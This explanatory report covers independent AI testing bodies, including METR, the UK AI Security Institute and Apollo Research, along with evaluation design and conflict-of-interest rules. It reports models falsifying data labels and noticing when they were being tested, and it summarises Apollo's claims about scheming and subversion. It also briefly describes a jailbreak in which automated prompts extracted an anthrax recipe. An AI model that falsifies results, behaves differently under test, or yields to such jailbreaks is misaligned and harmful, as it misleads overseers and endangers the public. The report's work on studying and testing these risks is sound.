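# Building independent third-party AI testing organisations: what testing for ethical and social harms can learn from safety testing

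## What independent AI testing is and who does it

Independent AI testing is the testing of an AI system by an organisation that neither built it nor uses it in its own products. The system is usually a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, or a tool built on one. Safety testers look for severe risks. They check whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its makers could lose control of it. Other testers look for ethical and social harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to mental health. Most of these harms arise when people use a system or when somebody uses it on them. Testing for social harms has a longer history, but safety testers have more money and see more of what happens inside AI companies.

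### Tests, audits and certificates

The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" come from product inspection. In a first-party test, a developer (the company that builds and trains a model) tests its own work. In a second-party test, a customer checks what it is buying. For AI, the customer is often a deployer, an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own product, service or decisions. A bank that tries out a CV-screening tool before signing the contract is doing second-party testing. The bank is not independent, because once it relies on the tool for hiring, it has its own reasons to prefer favourable results. A third-party evaluator is neither developer nor deployer, but it may still depend on the developer, since the term also covers a consultancy that the developer chose and pays.

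"Test", "audit" and "certification" also mean different things, though people use them interchangeably. In a test, someone gives a system tasks or questions and records what happens. A result such as 60 tasks completed out of 100 is not in itself a pass or a fail. In an audit, the auditor compares a company's claims or practices with a stated standard, and may read internal records and interview staff as well as run tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the fullest definition of an audit for the most capable ("frontier") models. They want third parties to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. In certification, a recognised body formally declares that a product or firm meets a standard, so that others can rely on the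 declaration without repeating the work.

The best-known safety tester, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is an American nonprofit whose staff had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Many observers took that work for an audit. METR replied that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything, and described the two exercises as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" or research collaborations. It gave three reasons. A non-disclosure agreement covered the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release the models. METR's access was also too limited. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, the testers saw several early versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task). They never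 had the released version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts.

That reply is unusually candid, since the organisation could have accepted the title without comment. It can also be used to check whether a test should be called an audit, by asking whether the tester had the released version, whether it could publish its findings, and whether any decision depended on them.

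METR's work has since become more regular. Its *Updates* for 2026 list pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, outside reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and three-week red-teaming exercises (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) on the systems each company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Across the field, however, Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who grant non-public access mostly do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work.

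### The safety testers

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. It announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation and took its present name that December. It is no longer small by the field's standards. METR lists 27 technical and 6 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Other private evaluators emerged around the same time, including Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their users and developers.

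Governments entered the field in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. Some months earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him how fast their systems were improving. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax and, when it refused, used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Testers report such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault.

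The AI Security Institute is now by far the largest public body of its kind among those whose figures are easy to find. Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. The newspaper's figure of roughly 100 employees in total therefore looks too low. DSIT (2026), the British science and technology ministry to which the institute belongs, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October 2026.

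Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It therefore depends on goodwill. This weakness became visible in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had done their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days.

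Other governments quickly followed Britain's example. An international network of government institutes, formed in November 2024, brings together nine countries and the European Union, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain now coordinates the network, whose members include Kenya, Singapore and Japan. The American member, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, stated that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

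Private evaluators have started to organise as a profession. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the forum's first standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 with seven people, including its co-founder Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI and is the lead author of the auditing paper. AVERI wants outside audits of frontier developers to become universal, but it plans to carry out only some pilots itself. "We're not trying to be the auditors exactly," Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*.

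### The auditors of social harm

Testing for social harm began earlier, mostly without the companies' help. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on a carefully chosen set of photographs of members of parliament. The study required no special access to the products. They misclassified the gender of fewer than 1% of light-skinned men, but the worst product misclassified about a third of dark-skinned women.

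Since 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Journalists have sometimes investigated the systems used in public benefits. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model Rotterdam had used to pick welfare recipients for fraud checks, and showed in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score.

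Each of these audits concerned a product with one job and a known group of affected people. The same method is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which has no single job and no known group of affected people. Humane Intelligence, an organisation that Rumman Chowdhury co-founded, tried another approach in August 2023, when it helped run a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker convention. More than 2,000 visitors tried to make eight language models produce unwanted output, including bias and misinformation. Chowdhury and several colleagues now also write under the name Independent AI Evaluation Foundation.

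Several American states have begun to plan for independent verification organisations, which are government-approved bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that most current designs concern catastrophic risk and assess the model at release, with little thought for the hospital or employer that later uses it. Hospitals and employers need tests in their own setting, and they rarely have the developer's information to run them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues have an interest in this argument, since a wider remit would mean more work for bodies like theirs. But the British government has publicly made the same distinction. When it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not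 focus on bias or freedom of speech, as ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* records.

The line between safety testing and testing for ethical and social harms is less clear in practice than in the announcement. The institute studies how AI might influence people's views, and has published work showing that chatbots can shift political opinions, which is manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that a frontier audit should cover. Bias is the harm that safety testers have most clearly declined to take on.

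### Who reports on social impacts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the first large count of how much testing for social harms is done. Between July and October 2025 they gathered 186 reports that developers had issued when releasing a model, by searching company websites for technical papers, model documentation, blog posts and press releases. They then collected 248 sources published after release, which were public leaderboards and peer-reviewed papers found by searching for each topic in turn. Of these 248, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who had tested rivals' models alongside their own.

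They scored every report on seven topics:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content such as hate speech
- performance that differs between groups of people
- environmental cost
- privacy
- financial cost
- the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content

A report scored 0 on a topic it left out and 1 for a vague remark, such as a sentence admitting that the model can show bias. A concrete result with little explanation, for instance a bare benchmark score, earned 2. A 3 required enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. (For the two cost topics they adapted the scale to disclosures about hardware and resources.)

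Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' 2.64. Among the large developers, Google averaged 1.30 across the seven topics at release, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Developers and third parties both covered sensitive content most consistently. One interviewee attributed this to fear of embarrassment, since corporate risk management already covers toxic output but not unequal performance. Labour conditions received the least attention, with about 8% of developers' release reports mentioning them.

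Average scores for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the same quarter of 2025. So developers once knew how to report on the environment and have largely stopped. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One called the environment "a touchy subject", and another said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The researchers also describe a decline in bias reporting, but that trend is less clear, because the 11 models from the last quarter they covered scored higher on bias than those of any quarter since early 2023.

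The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 partly reflects how the reports were selected and scored. A release report has to cover everything about a model and scores 0 for each topic it skips. The outside papers were included because they addressed one of the topics, and they had already passed peer review, so they were almost certain to score well for detail. The scores also measure how fully a report describes its tests, not how good the tests were. The paper acknowledges this limit, although its abstract calls the outside work "more rigorous". The evidence on which topics outsiders cover is safer to rely on. They have done a good deal of work on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, mostly on popular American models, followed by Chinese ones. They have produced almost nothing on labour, and their work on energy and costs is held back by a lack of figures that only the developer has.

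Reuel and colleagues reviewed reports from the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them from their study because those evaluations dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. They also left out effects on people and society that depend on how a model is deployed, including lost trust and growing inequality, and they did not examine finished products. Their count would therefore omit a test of a hiring tool, or a study of whether a chatbot leaves its teenage users worse off after six months.

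Testers can't measure harms of that sort with a well-designed set of photographs. They need records of real use, the developer's cooperation, or both. Safety testers have spent three years working out how to gain access to companies, whom to take money from and what to insist on publishing. Some of the arrangements they agreed to have been poor, so the question for testers of ethical and social harms is which ones are worth copying.

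## Choosing the harm and the claim to test

A new testing body usually starts from a worry that is too vague to test. For example, the founders of a small independent body might fear that a popular general-purpose chatbot responds badly when teenagers tell it about thoughts of self-harm. (The body is hypothetical, and all figures about it are illustrative.) "Responds badly" could mean that the chatbot gives dangerous information, talks a teenager out of asking for help, cuts the conversation off, or is so comforting that the teenager stops confiding in anyone else. Each of these needs its own test, and a chatbot could pass one and fail another.

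In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends two questions from a graduate-school journal club that critiqued scientific papers: what did the experiment measure, and what claims does that support? In Batalis's biosecurity example, a model may spot errors that testers have planted in published laboratory protocols. Even if the test is sound, that result is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose own experiment has failed. A tester designing a new test can settle the claim first and then work out what they would have to measure.

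A small body also has to choose among harms, because it can't test for all of them. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers make that choice for government-approved bodies, but their criteria are just as useful to a private body. They include how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people the system affects and how vulnerable those people are, how much the system does without a human, and whether existing oversight can assess it. The same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening justifies an outside test. The worry about teenage users ranks high on most of these criteria. A suicide is irreversible, the users are minors, and usually nobody else sees the conversation.

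### Four claims about subversion

Apollo Research offers a clear example of a test programme built around claims. Its subject is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Since people use that word for several different things, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the subject to subversion: whether a model ever tries to undermine the methods that align and control it or its successors. To go on developing frontier AI safely, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

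1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. If the model's reasoning turned to subversion, the developer would detect it.

The outside evaluator then tries to verify or falsify the claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this design to the whole field, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies it to OpenAI. Having four claims helps because each needs different evidence. Good test results bear on the second claim, but they can't make up for missing records of how the model behaved inside the company.

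The design also allows for an inconclusive result. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41–51% of samples also contained remarks by the model that it might be in a test, and the testers had only three days. They concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

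The approach comes from the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how developers could build one for scheming. In a safety case, the developer has to make the argument and the outsider looks for flaws in it. Testers of social harms seldom have such an argument to examine, because developers' release reports tend to omit these harms or mention them vaguely. The testers therefore often have to write the claim themselves, and the company can reply that it never promised that. Starting from a rule the company has already published can partly solve this problem. For example, Anthropic tests its models before release against its own usage policy on subjects that include self-harm, so an outsider could turn the same policy into a claim and check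 it.

### The teenage-user claim

The hypothetical body decides to test the claim that *among conversations of up to 50 turns in which a teenager discloses thoughts of self-harm to the chatbot, fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain method information or discouragement from seeking help.* A turn is one message and its reply. Method information is practical detail about how to hurt oneself, and discouragement means steering the teenager away from people who could help, such as a parent, a doctor or a crisis line. The turn limit and the rate are illustrative, and checking a rate this low would take thousands of test conversations and reliable graders.

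A limit of 1 in 1,000 is much stricter when it counts whole conversations instead of replies, and it is closer to what a parent would want to know. Suppose the body had written "fewer than 1 in 1,000 *replies*". If each reply independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, a chatbot would fail at least once in about 4.9% of 50-turn conversations (1 − 0.999^50), or roughly one in 20.

A chatbot could also satisfy the claim by ending every conversation at the first mention of self-harm, which would leave the teenager with nobody to talk to. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, advises testers to define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to measure two kinds of failure, harm and "overrefusal" (refusing to help when help would have been right). The body should therefore also count the conversations that the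 chatbot ended without offering any help, and publish that count beside the first.

### Drawing the evaluation boundary

A claim also has to specify what it covers, because a finding applies only to the exact system, use, users and setting that the tester examined, known as the evaluation boundary. Kalkar and colleagues list what a verification record should specify. For the teenage-user case, their list might look like this.

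| What the boundary specifies | Teenage-user case (all details illustrative) |
|---|---|
| The system, with its version, components and integrations | The chatbot's phone app in one dated version, with its standard instructions and safety filters on and its memory of past chats off |
| Its purpose, permitted and excluded uses, and operating environment | Everyday conversation and homework help at home; no products sold as therapy |
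| Users, operators, affected people, and who makes decisions | English-speaking users aged 13 to 17; the developer runs the app, and no human checks a reply before the teenager reads it |
| Inputs, outputs and outside tools that affect the results | Typed messages and written replies; no voice, pictures or web search |
| Controls and oversight within the scope of the finding | Teenage account settings and automatic crisis-line messages |
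| What the tester left out, and how that limits the conclusion | Other languages, voice chats and anything the teenager does afterwards; the finding supports no claim about these |

The first row alone can change what a result means. Anthropic runs its evaluations of suicide and self-harm conversations without Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model, to see the underlying model more clearly. That is reasonable for a developer trying to improve a model, but the app's users always get the model with those instructions, which could make its behaviour better or worse than the results show.

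Kalkar and colleagues also say that testers should not automatically apply a finding to another group of users, another setting or an updated model, and should never apply it to a company or brand in general. This is right, but repeating tests is expensive, and new models can arrive quickly. Apollo Research dates its assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to 9 July and 3 September 2026, eight weeks apart. A small organisation that spends six months on a careful study may publish a finding about a product that no longer exists. It would do well to build a test it can repeat cheaply, even if the first version is less ambitious.

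### Recording the plan first

Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to record a plan before testing begins that identifies the question, the system version, the intended use, the affected people, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The evaluator may change the plan, but must document and justify each change. The final report should separate the results of the planned tests from anything the evaluator found by exploring further.

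Suppose the teenage-user body finds failures in 3 conversations per 1,000, nearly all after the fortieth turn. It could shorten the limit to 30 turns, call longer chats unrealistic and announce a pass. A body hoping for headlines could cheat the other way, by widening its definition of discouragement until the chatbot failed. Either change might be defensible, but with a dated plan on file, readers can see that the body made the change after looking at the results.

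The plan should also state what would count as too little evidence. Kalkar and colleagues treat a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence as a valid outcome, so that a company can't gain by withholding information. They also expect evaluators to disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists. Many social harms will lack such a method for some time.

### Three layers of harm

The founders worried about what happens to teenagers, but the teenage-user claim is about what the chatbot writes. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) divides evaluation into three layers, which helps keep the two apart. At the capability layer, testers examine the technical system by itself, including its outputs and training data. At the human interaction layer, they study what happens when people use the system, which depends on who those people are and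 what they want from it. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on institutions, the economy and society, some of which appear only at scale.

In one of their examples, misinformation, a capability test can show that a model tends to produce false statements, but only a study of users can show whether anyone believes them. The third layer covers whether people come to trust the news less. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes the first layer as an early indicator of possible harm, but not sufficient evidence of actual harm.

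In the teenage-user case, a chatbot could easily meet the claim and still do damage, if teenagers found it so agreeable that they put off telling an adult for months. Another chatbot might fail the claim but affect hardly anyone, because teenagers had stopped reading its long replies. The harm also depends on how many conversations take place. If teenagers had 2 million such conversations a year (again an illustrative figure), even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 2,000 bad ones.

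The capability layer is still a reasonable place to start. It is the cheapest layer to test, outsiders can often test it without the developer's permission, and giving a suicidal child information about suicide methods is bad enough without a study of its effects. But it would be a mistake to call the chatbot "safe for teenagers" based on these tests. That claim belongs to the second layer, and supporting it requires records of real use or research with young people.

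### Whether the test measures what it claims to

Even within a single layer, a test can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure (the "construct"), which is often an abstraction such as fairness or wellbeing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence for construct validity, and each gives the testing body for teenage users something to check.

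- *Content validity* concerns coverage. Teenagers may disclose self-harm through jokes, slang or a question about "a friend". A test made up of blunt statements would cover only the part that is easiest to script.
- *Criterion validity* concerns agreement with an outside yardstick. Chatbots that do worse on the test should also do worse in records of real conversations, if the body can get any.
- *Convergent and discriminant evidence* concerns other measures. Scores should agree with clinicians' independent judgements of the same chatbots, and should not simply follow some unrelated quality.

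The last check catches a common fault. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that scores on safety benchmarks may mainly reflect how capable a model is. A newer chatbot might score higher only because it follows long conversations better, and a tester would then be wrong to report the higher score as greater care for teenagers.

A well-known failure in bias testing is that benchmarks do not always make clear what they are measuring. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reviews work by Blodgett and colleagues, who catalogued examples of this in four widely used fairness benchmarks. Some fairness benchmarks present a model with pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which contains a stereotype, and count how often the model rates the stereotyped one as more likely. If nobody has said what makes a sentence a stereotype, or how a preference for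 it would hurt anyone, it is unclear whether a fall in the score from 65% to 60% reflects progress or the model's reaction to an odd choice of words.

*Gender Shades*, the 2018 study of face-analysis products, is a sound measure by comparison, largely because it attempted less. The products claimed to identify gender, and the researchers, who already had an answer for every photograph, compared error rates between groups. Those error rates measure the construct (unequal accuracy) almost directly. But the finding is narrow, since it covers gender classification of politicians' portraits and would not by itself show how a police force's face-matching system performs on blurred video.

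Broader social constructs don't yet have a measure as solid as that. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is an attempt to build some, on a platform where clinicians, teachers and people with relevant experience help define what a test should measure. The aim is good, but expert involvement is only the first step in validation, because a panel can agree on a definition and still end up with test items that don't measure it.

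This problem is also common outside social-harm testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds, in which more than half rested on a contested definition or none, and a little under half had no reported justification or evidence of validity. A new body therefore can't assume that a popular test is a good one. *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far, though, in concluding that many benchmarks are "largely useless", since a benchmark without published evidence of validity may still work.

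### The objection from contested values

Some critics accept all this but still doubt that an independent body can verify social harms. They argue that everyone agrees a model should not help build a bioweapon, but people disagree about what is unfair, manipulative or hateful. On this view, a body that certifies a chatbot as "unbiased" would be presenting its own political views as a measurement.

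*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* accepts that many harms exist only in relation to competing values and interests. With hate speech, for instance, the same words may be an attack or protected expression depending on who says them and to whom. The teenage-user case raises similar difficulties. Suppose a teenager says that a parent is violent, and the chatbot advises telling a teacher instead of that parent. A crude rule would count this as discouraging the teenager from seeking help, though many clinicians might call it good advice. Anthropic acknowledges that users' intentions in these conversations are often ambiguous and that the right response is not always clear.

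The best reply is to separate the choice of values from the measurement. *The Benchmark Trap* describes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that does this in four parts. The *background concept* is the loose idea with all its competing meanings, in this case a harmful response to a teenager at risk. The *systematised concept* is the definition the testing body adopts, in this case giving method information or discouraging the teenager from seeking help, with a written rule for cases like the violent parent. The *measurement instrument* is the test conversations and the grading rules, and the *measurements* are the results. People whose values lead them to dispute the definition can still check whether the body applied it correctly, and a rival body can run the same conversations under a different definition.

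The same division applies to a hiring tool. Suppose it passes 30 in 100 men and 20 in 100 women. Whether that is unfair depends on what one thinks employers owe applicants, but evaluators can check the two rates without settling that question. Kalkar and colleagues similarly say that evaluators should make their normative choices explicit and keep their empirical claims open to challenge.

Safety testing also rests on value judgements, though people notice them less. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would let the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Somebody chose the number 50 rather than deriving it from an experiment, just as the teenage-user body chose 1 in 1,000.

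So the objection holds against vague verdicts such as "fair" or "ethical", but it doesn't show that outsiders can't verify social harms. It also leaves open who should choose the definition. Openness helps less where people disagree almost entirely about the definition, as they often do with political bias, because even a perfectly accurate count may then persuade nobody. A new body with little money and no reputation would be wise to begin with harms that people of very different politics would recognise, like those in the teenage-user claim.

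### Who should build the test

A body that has found a good claim may still be the wrong one to test it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, suggests sorting candidates first by whether they can build an evaluation and then by whether they are suitable.

Half of their criteria concern the risk: whether the work requires rare subject knowledge, whether it requires classified information, how urgently a test is needed, and how much prevention matters. If the harm is near and existing testing is inadequate, whoever can build a test quickest should go first. The more prevention matters, the more the builder's own incentives should favour preventing the harm, and if companies and outside testers both have reasons to be lenient, a publicly accountable government body should play a larger part. The other criteria concern the method: how much access to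 the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that the finished test works.

Different tests therefore suit different builders. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons may involve classified material and deep access, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign it to government institutes. When the dangerous information is already public, they would have governments fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to build tests too. Companies have the expertise and access and can work cheaply, but they have an interest in good results, so outsiders need to be able to verify their tests. Thurnherr and colleagues do not give university researchers a separate category and mention them mainly as recipients of grants.

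All their worked examples concern biology or cyberattack, but the criteria apply fairly easily to the teenage-user case. The test is urgent, requires no secret information and, at the capability layer, requires no more access than an ordinary account provides. The developer also has an obvious interest in passing. These points suggest using an independent body or a university group with a grant. The university may be better suited to any later research with real teenagers, since it has experience of ethical review.

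The criterion of expertise fits less well. Thurnherr and colleagues treat expertise as specialist knowledge of a subject or technique, but a test of this kind also needs people who have been suicidal teenagers, or have looked after one, because they know how such conversations go. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* points out that clinicians and others with this knowledge often lack the technical capacity to build a benchmark. Developers can bring them in. Anthropic, for example, works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience. A small body with no product to defend can recruit the same sort of people.

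## Legal form, staff and conflict-of-interest rules

The teenage-user body needs a legal form before it can hire those people. The form determines who signs the employment contracts and who can dismiss the director. It also affects whether the body can afford to turn a company down. Existing evaluators have tried at least four forms, and an AI company can gain power over an evaluator under any of them.

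### Four kinds of organisation

METR is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders and must spend any surplus on its mission. Its funding comes from donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It can therefore refuse a company's terms and still pay its staff.

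METR would find it harder to manage without the companies' goodwill. Several developers have given it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which they sell model use), which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, estimates that the tokens would fetch many millions of dollars if METR resold them, and argues that an organisation which refuses cash but accepts tokens is not independent. Buying the tokens would hardly solve this, because METR would then be a customer of the companies it tests. But a company can withdraw free tokens, and METR would then lose resources for its research and engineering as well as an evaluation report.

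Transluce is also a nonprofit, but it earns some of its income. It offers Docent, software that helps people analyse the behaviour of AI agents. In an appeal for donations, Transluce said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding. It hoped to grow this into a sustainable business, with donations subsidising work in the public interest when commercial incentives conflict with it. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, has a more concrete safeguard. According to *We are committed to transparency*, it caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual total, and it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. A new body could adopt the same cap fairly easily, since its board could check the percentage.

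Apollo Research has moved furthest from the charity model. It began under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that gives a project a legal home and handles its money. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand for its work. The company raised money from investors and bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer.

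To protect its purpose, Apollo Research reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first to hold the seat. If the board grows to six, the sixth seat will also go to a mission director. Apollo's announcement mentions no veto, and without one a single mission director can't stop the other two directors from accepting a lucrative contract.

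The new company also has a product team, which builds tools for monitoring AI agents and is looking for its first customers among companies at the frontier of developing or using those agents. Some of these customers could be companies it evaluates. An evaluator that hopes to sell OpenAI a monitoring tool has a reason not to annoy OpenAI, and also a reason to exaggerate the dangers that the tool detects. This is already an issue, because OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

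Apollo Research published *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) two months before it changed its legal form. Under these norms, it generally charges a fair market price for its work and refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and any work that would misrepresent its research. None of the published rules covers product sales.

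The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a ministry. It has no donors or investors to please, but ministers control its budget and remit and can change both without its consent. Companies influence it in other ways. According to an article in the online journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the institute recruited heavily from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, which helped it win the companies' trust. The article is favourable to the institute, and its author holds a policy fellowship from Google, whose models the institute tests. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* classes the institute as a second party, alongside OpenAI's own red-teaming network. The label is a poor fit because the institute isn't buying the models, but it reflects the institute's reliance on the companies' goodwill.

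Consultancies are the newest type of evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of the company's evaluators, along with METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Kalkar and colleagues describe the partnership as the start of a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture is a listed company that answers to its shareholders and earns tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it from advising other businesses on technology. It could give up any one evaluation contract with little effect on its income.

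Whether Accenture is independent depends on the test. Anthropic's test is that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets a different test, that the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. A firm of Accenture's size could do a great deal of business with Anthropic without depending on it, and would then pass Anthropic's test but fail the Forum's. The Forum's test is better here because the partner who manages a large client's account wants to keep it, however small its share of the firm's worldwide revenue.

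A small nonprofit is probably the best legal form for the teenage-user body. It could start under a fiscal sponsor that handles its payroll and accounting. One advantage it has over METR is that its first test requires only an ordinary user account, so the developer has little to withhold from it.

### What AEF-1 requires

No legal form removes these pressures, so evaluators have also written rules to limit them. The most detailed are in the Forum's standard, AEF-1, which runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, its sharpest critic, quotes the clauses on conflicts of interest, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the working conditions. The main requirements are these:

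- *Ownership and control.* Under section 2.2, the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- *Disclosure.* Under section 2.4, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- *Equity.* Section 2.4(3) extends this to any equity stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator.
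- *Employment.* Section 2.4(5) concerns whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the tested company or a direct competitor.
- *Access.* The evaluator needs at least open-ended queries to the model and ideally access to its internals, with enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- *Editorial control.* The evaluator decides the scope and methods of the work and how to present the results.

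The Forum's open letter of September 2026, which has more than 100 signatories, also says that evaluators who work inside frontier companies should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. It says the companies should neither own nor govern these evaluators, and it calls on evaluators to mitigate their conflicts of interest as well as disclose them. Mitigation matters because a person can disclose a conflict and then continue as before.

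The simplest way to mitigate a personal conflict is recusal, where the person takes no part in the work. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. METR's public summary of its policy leaves more room for judgement, since METR mitigates conflicts "where possible" and discloses the rest in its reports.

Even with editorial control, a tester may not be able to publish all its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers about the redactions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

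The teenage-user body would easily meet most of AEF-1's requirements, because no developer controls it, an ordinary account allows open-ended queries, and nobody else has to approve its report. Its harder problems concern its own people, the area where AEF-1 is weakest.

### The gaps in the rules

Doubts about evaluators' independence reached the general press in autumn 2026. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported open questions about the field's science and independence. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) described lawmakers who were still learning about the pitfalls of the audits they wanted to make mandatory. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticised the Forum itself and asked who its twelve members were and who funded them. Some people involved in the project pointed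 to AEF-1 in reply. Bak-Coleman read it and published a second post, on 3 December, about its loopholes.

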